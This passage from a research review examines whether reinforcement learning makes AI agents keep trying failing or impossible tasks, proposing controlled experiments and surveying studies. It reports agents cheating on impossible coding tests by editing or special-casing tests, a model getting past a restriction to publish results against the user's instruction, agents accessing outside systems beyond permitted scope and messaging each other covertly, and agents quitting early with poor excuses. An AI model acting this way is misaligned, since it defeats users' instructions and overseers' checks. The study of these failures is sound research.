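Copies of the model may learn different amounts even if their training updates push them equally on average. With groups of eight attempts, the copies trained on the short run with every success rewarded would get about 496 groups containing both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, while the copies with hidden reward withholding would get about 1,424. In puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the number of groups containing a success was a better predictor of whether a model learned a rare action than the number of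 successful attempts. The researchers should therefore save each copy at several points in training and compare versions that solve the same share of a new set of tasks.

Some training runs already withhold rewards by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject valid answers written in an unexpected form. Comparing models trained with a strict checker and a more lenient one would be an easier first test, but the rejections would not be random, because they depend on how the model writes its answers.

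In the last three conditions, the agent can read the failures. Each run of rejections ends in a pass in the failures-before-passes condition, but none does in the failures-without-passes condition, so the sequential memory account predicts less persistence there. The account based on unrewarded stopping predicts the same difference, because continuing led to passes only in the failures-before-passes condition.

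Removing the agent's choice to stop during training can distinguish these two explanations. If the training program orders every retry and leaves those orders out of the weight update, the agent gets no direct credit for choosing to continue. It still reads several failures followed by a pass, which should be enough for the sequential memory explanation to apply. That explanation predicts that when a later test allows stopping, copies of the agent trained this way will persist about as long as copies that chose to retry.

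Each copy should train under only one condition, because a learner's experience with one schedule can affect how it behaves on another. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes Svartdal's suggestion that the richer schedule lowers persistence on the leaner one, and the leaner schedule raises persistence on the richer one. A single model trained on both would also use the same weights for each, so the difference in persistence could shrink or reverse for reasons mostly unrelated to the schedules.

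The experiment would also need many separately trained copies of the agent. In the study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs with identical settings could end with opposite results, one learning to switch tools on every rule and another on none. A thousand test episodes can measure one copy precisely, but they still count as a single training run. Ten copies per condition would require 60 runs, so a small model is the practical choice.

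### Testing the copies on impossible tasks

The test should mix impossible tasks with solvable ones, because if every task were impossible, an agent could learn to stop at once. Some impossible tasks should look like the training tasks, and others should show early signs that they differ. Every copy of the agent should be able to submit an answer, report that the task seems impossible, or stop without an answer.

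A limit of 50 attempts would be too low if it can be reasonable to continue after 218 failures. Each attempt should be short, such as finding a code or repairing a few lines, so that several hundred fit in one episode. Researchers could also write the failures into the text in advance and measure the probability that the agent continues at each point. This would give every copy of the agent the same evidence, though an agent may respond differently to failures it did not produce.

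The main measures would be:

- the number of attempts before the agent stops or reports failure
- the probability of continuing after each number of failures, compared with the base model
- the number of expected passes missed, calculated from the success rate in training
- the share of attempts that repeat an earlier one without a relevant change
- the difference between the stopping point and the number of failures that would justify stopping
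- the share of difficult but solvable tasks that the agent eventually passes

The last measure is needed because a copy could do well on all the others by giving up early on everything. The count of missed passes is included because it can change which group looks more persistent, as with the children's coins.

Several controls would keep other causes from looking like an effect of reward history:

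- The training update should not divide by episode length or by the group's standard deviation.
- Unfinished episodes should count like any other failure, and all copies should have the same limits on tokens and turns.
- The prompt should neither praise persistence nor warn against wasting effort.
- The copies should have equal skill and be equally likely to continue after one failure, or the researchers should report how far they differed.
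- Someone who does not know the training conditions should judge whether two attempts are relevantly different.

Testing the effect of task order requires a separate comparison. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* provides a useful model, because two groups in its experiment got the same number of shocks, one at increasing intervals and the other at decreasing intervals. Copies of the agent could likewise train on the same tasks, some from easy to hard and others from hard to easy. The copies would still get different numbers of mixed groups, so using the same tasks would not guarantee equal training.

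### Results that would count against each account

No single comparison tests every explanation, and researchers could defend some explanations after a failed prediction by changing their assumptions about what the agent remembers. They should settle those assumptions before training starts.

| Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Expected rewards | Hidden-withholding copies stop after as many failures as full-pay copies |
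| Frustration | Persistence learned through failures before passes does not spread to new tasks or methods |
| Sequential memory | Failures before passes produce no more persistence than failures without passes |
| Behavioural momentum | Copies with equal rates of reward per step differ clearly in persistence |
| Hidden states | Copies persist equally on impossible tasks that resemble training and on tasks that clearly do not |
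| Inhibitory associations | Copies with more unrewarded responses are just as willing to start |
| Stopping never paid | Hidden withholding increases persistence at equal skill, or copies with no choice to stop persist as long as those that chose to retry |
| Sensible inference | Copies stop after the same number of failures whether solvable tasks yield to half of attempts or 2 per cent |

If hidden withholding shows no effect, failures the agent can read could still produce a partial reinforcement effect. Finding an effect would be more surprising, because neither the scores nor the withheld rewards appear in the text. It would mean that the rate of reward had changed the weights in a way that differences in skill or average updates could not explain.

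Rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would test the rival account more directly. If agents persist because stopping earns no reward, they should persist less once it does, in both the lean and rich conditions. If the lean copies still continue longer when skill and the reward for stopping are equal, reward history has some effect of its own. Researchers would have to add this reward during training, because changing the score only at the test would not affect an agent that never sees it.

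After the main test, the researchers could check the predictions about continued training by training some copies further on impossible tasks only. With either kind of baseline, the average willingness to continue should barely change.

The comparison could also fail if every copy uses all its attempts, because that would hide any difference between conditions. The researchers should run a small trial to check that the base model sometimes stops before using all its attempts. If it never does, they could subtract the same small penalty from every copy's reward for each attempt during training. But if the penalty is large enough, an agent trained with rare success should stop sooner than one trained with frequent success, so they would have to calculate the sensible stopping point for each condition before deciding which result counts as over-persistence.

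## Controlled comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested a model, trained it by reinforcement learning and tested it again. This is simpler than training copies of one model on different reward histories, but it measures only the effect of the training as a whole. Researchers can't tell from it which part of the training caused a change, because the model went through rewards, failures, practice and a new set of tasks all at once.

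### Trying the key again or switching to the hammer

The most exact measurements come from the puzzle game that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built. In one version, the model can try to open a locked chest with a key, which is the familiar tool, or with a hammer. When the key fails, the game replies "nothing", whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed and only the hammer will work. The model therefore has to decide how many times the key must fail before giving up on it.

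The researchers wrote all of the models' initial training text, so they knew what each model had learned to expect before it received any reward. A scripted player played 9 million games, and after each failure it switched tools with a probability equal to the true chance that the lock had changed. The researchers trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on these games and then with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the model left the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise.

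| Locks that have changed | Failures so far | True chance that this lock has changed | Switches before reinforcement learning | Switches afterwards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the scripted player had. Afterwards they switched less when the key was the better choice and more when the hammer was. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that this training makes agents "decisive, not stubborn". On new problems, the training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and perfect play. Reward did not strengthen use of the key in every situation, even though the key had worked in most of the rewarded games.

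The experiment varied how often locks changed, and therefore how often the key worked. A first try with the key opens the chest 76 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of locks have changed, and 56 per cent of the time if 30 per cent have. The models gave up on the key sooner when it worked less often, the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. But they already did this before reinforcement learning. This was reasonable, because a failure is stronger evidence of a changed lock when more locks have changed.

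Varying how often a working key fails by chance would be closer to partial reinforcement, but the study kept this at 20 per cent. If a working key failed half the time, a perfect player would switch after four failures instead of two, according to the study's formula. A model that learned with such keys could therefore show something like the partial reinforcement effect just by playing well.

### When the right action is rare

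Reinforcement learning did make the models less likely to switch from the key to the hammer when they hardly ever tried the hammer to begin with. To produce such models, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted player's games with those of a player who switched only after four failures, too late to win within the move limit. When one in 23 decisions after two failures in these games was a switch, the model learned to switch in nine of ten training runs with small groups. When the share was one in 232 or lower, it didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs. The key still earned rewards in those 90 runs, and training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

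In an experiment with nine pairs of obstacles and tools, models almost always learned to switch tools for all nine pairs or for none. Over 210 runs, they learned none of the switches 138 times, all nine 53 times and only some of them 19 times. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. A habit of retrying might spread in the same way, from tasks where retrying was rewarded to tasks where it never could be.

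The number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won predicted how likely a run was to learn the switch. With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning it, rising to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. The total number of attempts mattered less, because a second such attempt in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts per run, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. More training also helped. At a rate of one switch in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times the original amount of training.

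These numbers are specific to the game, but the same reasoning applies to stopping. Under a pass-or-fail reward, reporting that a task is impossible can never win in any group, so more training would not help the agent learn to do it. The study didn't test this because its game had no option to stop.

The result also needs checking in larger models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the same choices to four public versions of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different stages of training. Later versions were more likely to switch after a failure. But the final version won only 60 per cent of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so the researchers could not train it on the game.

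### Choosing between buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, also found that reinforcement learning made models more willing to try alternatives. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family chose repeatedly between buttons with different average rewards. The text they were given listed the reward for every earlier choice, so they could respond to their own rewards within an episode, as rats can but most agents can't.

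Before reinforcement learning, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried an average of 6.5 of the ten buttons in 50 choices and tended to settle early on the best one it had found. Even when its written reasoning was correct, it chose the best button so far 64 per cent of the time. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the text, however little reward it had given. If coding agents have the same bias, a retry loop could sustain itself, because every repeat adds another copy of the action to the text.

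After reinforcement learning, the models explored more, although still less than they should have. The problems differed in how noisy their rewards were, but the comparison was between models before and after training. The buttons kept giving rewards throughout, so the comparison has no equivalent of extinction.

### An old action under a new task

In a study that seems to point the other way, reinforcement learning increased a different kind of persistence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took recorded moments from an agent's work and replaced the task with one that made the agent's next recorded action wrong. For example, an agent on a shopping page might have selected blue because the user wanted a blue product. The researchers changed the request to red, left the rest of the text unchanged and checked whether the model still selected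 blue.

The comparison covers 458 pairs of old and new tasks in three simulated environments. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-4B, chose the old action before training, after 200 updates of GRPO, and after separate training to imitate recorded episodes.

| Environment | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
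| Science experiments | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Online shop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reinforcement learning increased this behaviour in all three environments, and imitation increased it in two. Imitation involves no rewards, so the behaviour does not require them. The increases are hard to compare in size because the two training methods used different amounts and kinds of data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict the next action from the current page and the steps so far, without using the task description. Consistent with this, both kinds of training reduced the weight of the task description in the model's internal calculations and increased the weight of the current page. A modified form of reinforcement learning also penalised some unsuccessful responses when they appeared under a similar but different task. The old action then fell to 8.6, 1.1 and 28.4 per cent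 in the three environments, but remained above its starting level in each.

These results are evidence that training can make an agent less responsive to its instructions, but they don't measure how long it continues after failures begin. The old action in these tests was wrong for the new request, but it had not failed, and the model had seen no error message or run of missed rewards. Ignoring a changed request and repeating a failing method are different behaviors, and an agent could do either without the other.

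The study did not vary the rate of reward. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B passed 70 per cent of new tasks in the shop and 22 per cent in the science environment, and the old action had increased by more percentage points in the shop. A simple partial reinforcement account would predict a larger increase in the science environment, but the two environments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that account.

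### Questions that have no answer

Declining to answer an unanswerable question is somewhat like stopping work on an impossible task. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. After training, all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions on three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

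The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that had no answer, often because a necessary fact was missing. Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable test questions that each model declined to answer after each kind of training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with unanswerable examples | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with unanswerable examples |
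|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |

This supports the simpler explanation of persistence, that models keep going because stopping earns nothing. Both kinds of training rewarded correct answers in the same way, but in one of them declining could also earn a reward, and three of the four models learned to decline. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems usually fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on a small set of competition questions.

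The smallest model hardly changed when 10 per cent of its problems were unanswerable, but when 30 per cent were, it declined about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions. This resembles the puzzle-game result, in which models learned an action only after it had succeeded often enough, although Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They also cite the improvement's spread from mathematics to factual questions as evidence that the models learned to reason about what they don't know. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 100 per cent.

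In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After the final stage, it was less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for clear-cut answers had too much influence on how the model handled uncertainty.

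The study's best-known figure, an average drop of 24 per cent, comes from a different comparison, between two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and the ordinary models they were made from. Both reasoning models had learned to reason by imitating other models' worked answers, so the drop does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also make models write much more when a question has no answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote an average of 219 tokens on these problems and pointed out the missing information 44 per cent of the time. S1.1, a reasoning model trained from it by imitation, wrote an average of 5,024 tokens and pointed out the missing information 16 per cent of the time. In another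 test, a smaller model developed the same tendency after training on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable questions.

Fan and colleagues propose that the habit could have started in DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly by reinforcement learning, and spread to other models through imitation. They also suggest that the original training did too little to limit length. But their study compares different models, not one model before and after reinforcement learning. Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 identified the missing information 55.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any of the ordinary models on the same problems.

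The problem seems to continue in newer work. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that seven reasoning models reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. It compares these models with ordinary versions of the same models and attributes the reasoning models' poorer results to reasoning training. The comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other ways of training a reasoning model, and it doesn't vary the rate of reward.

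### Noticing a problem and continuing anyway

Models often keep trying to solve a problem after noticing that something is wrong with it. In 95.5 per cent of its responses to the grade-school problems with a missing number, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be answered, on average by about the second step of its reasoning. It declined to answer or asked for the missing information in only 16.5 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally understand whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that understanding.

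Agents can do the same. In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let the model ask the user a question. In the online shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took an action in 960 of 1,000 responses, and in 920 of those it acknowledged that it did not know what the user wanted.

These models detected the problem early and still continued, so slow detection, the oldest explanation of the partial reinforcement effect, can't be the main reason they persisted. Their persistence fits better with training in which declining to answer never earned a reward. However, Fan and colleagues measured doubt only on unanswerable questions. If DeepSeek-R1 also expresses doubt about most answerable questions, its early doubt would be little reason to stop.

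These evaluations all cover a single answer or a single next action. A model that writes 5,000 tokens about a missing number is persisting in some sense, but it gets no external feedback that an attempt has failed, whereas an agent whose tests keep failing gets much clearer evidence of failure.

### Whether failed episodes become longer

An increase in turns or tool calls during training would be more direct evidence about agents. Yang and colleagues' command-line agent took about three times as many turns after reinforcement learning, and some of its long episodes ended in failure. But the reported failures don't show how much longer failed episodes became, and the agent trained with partial credit rather than strictly pass-or-fail rewards.

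*R²PO* gives the clearest separate figures for right and wrong answers. In its experiment on single-answer mathematics, only the wrong answers grew longer, by about 5 per cent. A partial reinforcement effect could produce this pattern, but so could GRPO's division by response length.

The average length of failed episodes can also mislead because training changes which tasks the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails ten short tasks and ten long ones, then learns to solve all the short ones. The average then rises even if the agent spends as many turns as before on every task it still fails. A fair comparison would use only tasks the agent fails both before and after training, and count the turns after the first clear sign of failure.

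### Separating intermittent reward from reward in general

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models at different rates of reward and then compared how long they kept trying impossible tasks. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues came closest because the key worked more often in some of their conditions than in others, but those conditions also changed what a failure meant. Shi and colleagues varied whether declining could earn a reward but did not vary how often a correct answer earned one.

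Comparing a model before and after training is like testing rats before they have ever pressed a lever and again after partial reinforcement, without a second group that gets a pellet for every press. The trained rats would press longer without food than untrained rats, but so would rats rewarded for every press, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of partial reinforcement. The agent studies likewise lack an otherwise similar model that failed less often in training.

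Controlled comparisons also need a model trained without rewards. Imitation training made models more likely to repeat an old action in two of Liu and colleagues' three environments, and it made S1.1 write far more about questions it could not answer. If a model trained only to imitate an agent's long episodes persisted as much as the agent, its persistence could come from practice at continuing rather than from the reward schedule.

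## How frontier agents behave on failing and impossible tasks

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, go through several kinds of training, and their developers publish few of the details. Outside researchers can give these models impossible tasks and record what they do, but usually can't find out how often the models passed tasks during training or what reward they got for stopping. The evidence therefore shows how the models behave more clearly than why. Some agents keep working when they should stop, while others stop with most of their time left.

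### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

A coding task becomes impossible if its tests contradict its instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applied this idea to 452 tasks from two existing collections. In 349 of them the agent has to fix a bug in real software, and the other 103 are hard algorithm problems. A language model rewrote the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected answer, so the same code would have to pass both.

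The researchers checked the software tasks by running the known correct fix and an empty fix against the new tests. They removed any version whose tests either fix passed, which was 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They couldn't check the algorithm problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues prompted agents to follow the instructions when a test conflicted with them, to stop and explain the problem, and not to change the tests. An agent can pass only by breaking these rules, for example by editing the test or writing code that gives a special answer when the test runs. The researchers call the share of tasks a model passes this way its cheating rate.

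GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off software tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off algorithm problems. On the conflicting software tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 per cent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

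The cheating rate doesn't measure persistence. An agent that makes ten honest attempts and one that stops after a single honest attempt both count as not cheating. An agent that edits the test on its first try counts as cheating, even though it hardly persisted. The agents in the main experiments also had to complete a fixed number of turns, so they had no real opportunity to quit.

Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 33 to 38 per cent and honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed. But the cheating rate rose only five points, so most of the cheating did not depend on the extra attempts.

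Letting the agents stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect on some models. In this version, an agent that found an error in the task could submit a short message asking for help, which ended the episode. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly, so the agents were not quitting everything. GPT-5 and o3 could evidently stop on many impossible tasks when they had an explicit way to do so, and a good part of their apparent over-persistence came from a setup that kept them working.

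The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting algorithm problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when their only instructions were to implement the function and leave the tests alone. With a prompt to stop and explain any test that contradicted the instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. Performance on the original problems showed no statistically significant difference between prompts. The effect was smaller on the conflicting software tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 66 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 per cent.

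Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a software task when the original was easier. They had expected the opposite. A simple partial reinforcement account would predict the most persistence on the kinds of task that models rarely passed in training. The result is only weak evidence against that account, because cheating on a hard task can itself take a lot of work, such as understanding many files first.

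### Impossible tasks in the 2026 system cards

Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic measures how often its models cheat on impossible coding tasks, with and without a prompt that discourages cheating. The figures below come secondhand from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from an article about Claude Opus 4.7 on the technology site allthings.how. The figures also cover tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen.

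| Model | Coding, no special prompt | Coding, prompt against cheating | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | no figure | no figure |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often on the coding tasks without the special prompt, but the prompt changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more. Models with the same default tendency can therefore differ in how easily an instruction overrides it. Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit 40 attempts per figure. If so, 45 and 37.5 per cent differ by only three attempts.

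None of these rates measures how many times a model tried before it cheated or stopped. *Reward Hacking* also mentions models retrying failed actions hundreds of times, which is much closer to what animals do in an extinction experiment. The paper just lists this among other unwanted behaviours, so it could be common or very rare.

### A model built for long work

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment. During internal use, OpenAI noticed that the new model often kept trying instead, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction.

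In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that blocked publication. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

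The new model appears clearly more persistent than the earlier ones, though the post gives examples and no counts. It was also better at finding weaknesses, which may partly explain its persistence. OpenAI says the earlier models were less persistent and couldn't find a way through, and an agent that has run out of ideas has less reason to continue. The hour of work also differed from a rat's presses in extinction because it was productive, ending with the results on the public site.

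Forgetting may have contributed as well. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as episodes grew longer, and that training them to remember helped them follow instructions for longer. Liu and colleagues' experiments with swapped tasks suggest something similar, because reinforcement learning made agents less responsive to the task description. An agent that no longer takes account of its instructed limits may look determined to break them.

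### Tasks that no model had solved

In the same month, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents went beyond the scope OpenAI had permitted and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately also exchanged messages on an improvised board. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

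The report describes the agents as persistent, rarely giving up on any ExploitGym task. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found in its own records that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700. After reading many of the agents' records, the research organisation METR similarly concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake.

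But the pattern does not mean that failure made these agents more persistent. Unsolved tasks would dominate the board even if every agent simply worked until it passed or ran out of budget, because an agent has no reason to look for help once it solves its task but can otherwise keep looking until its budget runs out. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible, so continuing with them could be sensible.

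Agents with higher reasoning settings took part in the message board more often. OpenAI had given some of them far more room to reason than its public products allow, to measure the most the models could do. A larger reasoning budget can increase participation without making an agent more persistent. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance at each step of starting to look for an unintended solution, it has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 1,000. Researchers therefore need to compare models at the same budget to tell whether one is more persistent than another.

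Prompts and surrounding software also had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing a simple research prompt with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate by more than 99 per cent. The test can't show whether Codex's instructions make agents stop sooner, because an agent that spent its whole budget on honest attempts at an impossible task would still do well on it.

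### When a seemingly impossible training task pays

OpenAI's most relevant finding for partial reinforcement comes from training, where some tasks can't be completed as intended. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but its runs are so large that some remain. In May, for example, an agent was given an unintentionally impossible training task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach. The agent still reasoned about the task at length and looked for other ways to get the files.

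On other tasks that looked impossible, agents received positive rewards for unintended solutions. One task was to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. After exploring its environment widely, the agent found an unintended way to change it. Another task was to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, and the agent obtained the original and copied it. This second task may have been possible by honest means, but the unintended solution was easier.

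OpenAI found that, over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their environments in ways it had not permitted. The behaviour was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Seemingly impossible tasks were thus not pure extinction for these agents, because some of those tasks were sometimes rewarded.

This changes the earlier calculation about stopping, in which the average push towards going on was q(1 − q)v and impossible tasks contributed nothing. Suppose the agent goes on 80 per cent of the time and finds something the check accepts on one in 50 seemingly impossible tasks. The average push is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.0032, which is a fifth of the push from a task with a one-in-ten chance of passing, but it is always towards going on. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't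 published the rates or the details of its training method.

An episode in which several failures end in reward fits Capaldi's theory well, but it fits the simpler explanation that stopping was not rewarded equally well. To choose between them, OpenAI would need to train two more versions of the model, one never rewarded for unintended solutions and one for which seemingly impossible tasks nearly always ended in reward. A difference between the original model and the first version would show that rewarding unintended solutions matters, but only a comparison with the second would show whether occasional reward has a special effect.

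The agent could also be drawing a reasonable conclusion from its training. If a fifth of the training tasks that looked impossible had a passing solution, the next such task has about a one-in-five chance of having one too. With no penalty for extra steps, it is worth continuing. The agent would misjudge a task only if its users' tasks differed from those in training, for example because the users wouldn't accept an unintended solution.

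In these cases, the agents explored, tried different tools and looked for other routes to the same result, so the behavior that training reinforced was also closer to foraging than to pressing a lever again.

### Agents that stop too early

Other frontier agents have the opposite problem. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. In each task, the agent has to improve a program that works but performs poorly, and its score rises with the size of the improvement. On speed tasks, an agent scores 0 for no progress and 0.5 for matching a human-written solution.

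Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and Grok-4-20 0.35, below several open models. Xu and colleagues attribute these two low scores mainly to stopping too early, so early stopping is not limited to weak models.

One two-hour task was to speed up attention, a calculation at the centre of most language models. Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes and tests in about 40 minutes and cut the running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18. Grok-4-20 ran the test program once and stopped soon afterwards. Across all the tasks, the number of steps an agent took predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did.

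Xu and colleagues also read all 302 attempts that scored 0, out of 1,188 by the 11 main models. Some agents submitted too soon, while others ran out of time before submitting anything. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent so long reasoning between actions that it took fewer than ten before time ran out in nine of its 12 attempts at programming graphics processors. Running time alone is therefore a poor measure of persistence, because a long episode can contain very few actions.

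Persistent agents tend to score higher, but skill could explain both, because an agent that keeps finding improvements has good reason to continue. Xu and colleagues partly tested whether persistence itself raises scores by running four models with different agent programs, the software that passes instructions and tool results to the model. One program included an instruction to keep optimising and not to submit at the first pass. With that program, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 on 25 tasks at $2.05 per attempt, compared with 0.21 at $0.40 per attempt with a more lightweight program. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the persistent program than with the standard one. The programs differed in more than this instruction, so its separate effect is unknown.

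Two papers from October 2026 describe agents that stopped because they judged their work complete. In one, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Qwen3.5-27B had 12 hours to write a program that combines several views of a scene into one three-dimensional model. It stopped after 12.1 minutes, less than 2 per cent of its time, because it had scored highly on a quality measure it designed itself and concluded that the result was excellent. The measure used a single view, so it could not detect surfaces visible only from other angles. The paper contrasts this with a model trained on examples of long agent work, and credits the training with helping agents to keep checking and improving. This is a single illustrative case, so it does not show how often each model stopped early.

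In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly declared that their code for graphics processors was optimal and then waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them did not help much, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop and mostly made the same decision again. Earlier text can therefore keep an agent from working, just as a record of repeated actions can keep it retrying. The paper also found that several short sessions could outperform one long session with the same total budget.

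Some users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 report a stranger form of early stopping, in which agents leave out large parts of a task, or confirm that they have not met the conditions for stopping and then stop anyway with a poor excuse. The problem seems worst on large, difficult tasks and after a period without much progress. Other users say the same models eagerly take extra steps that nobody requested. These are impressions from ordinary use, but Opus 4.6 also did best at long-running work in AutoLab, so the same model may seem persistent in one setting and quick to quit in another.

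### Separating the possible causes

Prompts, budgets and agent programs can change how long a model works without changing its weights, so reward history can't explain those effects. Reward history could still influence how strongly a model responds to an instruction to stop. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 reacted very differently to the same kind of prompt, presumably because of something in their training. Anthropic has not said whether the two models differed in how often they passed tasks in training.

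Capability alone doesn't determine whether an agent continues when it is failing. A more capable agent has more methods to try, which may be why OpenAI's new model continued where earlier ones gave up. But greater capability can also help an agent recognise an impossible task. Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's tests, and GPT-5.4 stopped sooner in AutoLab than several models that scored higher.

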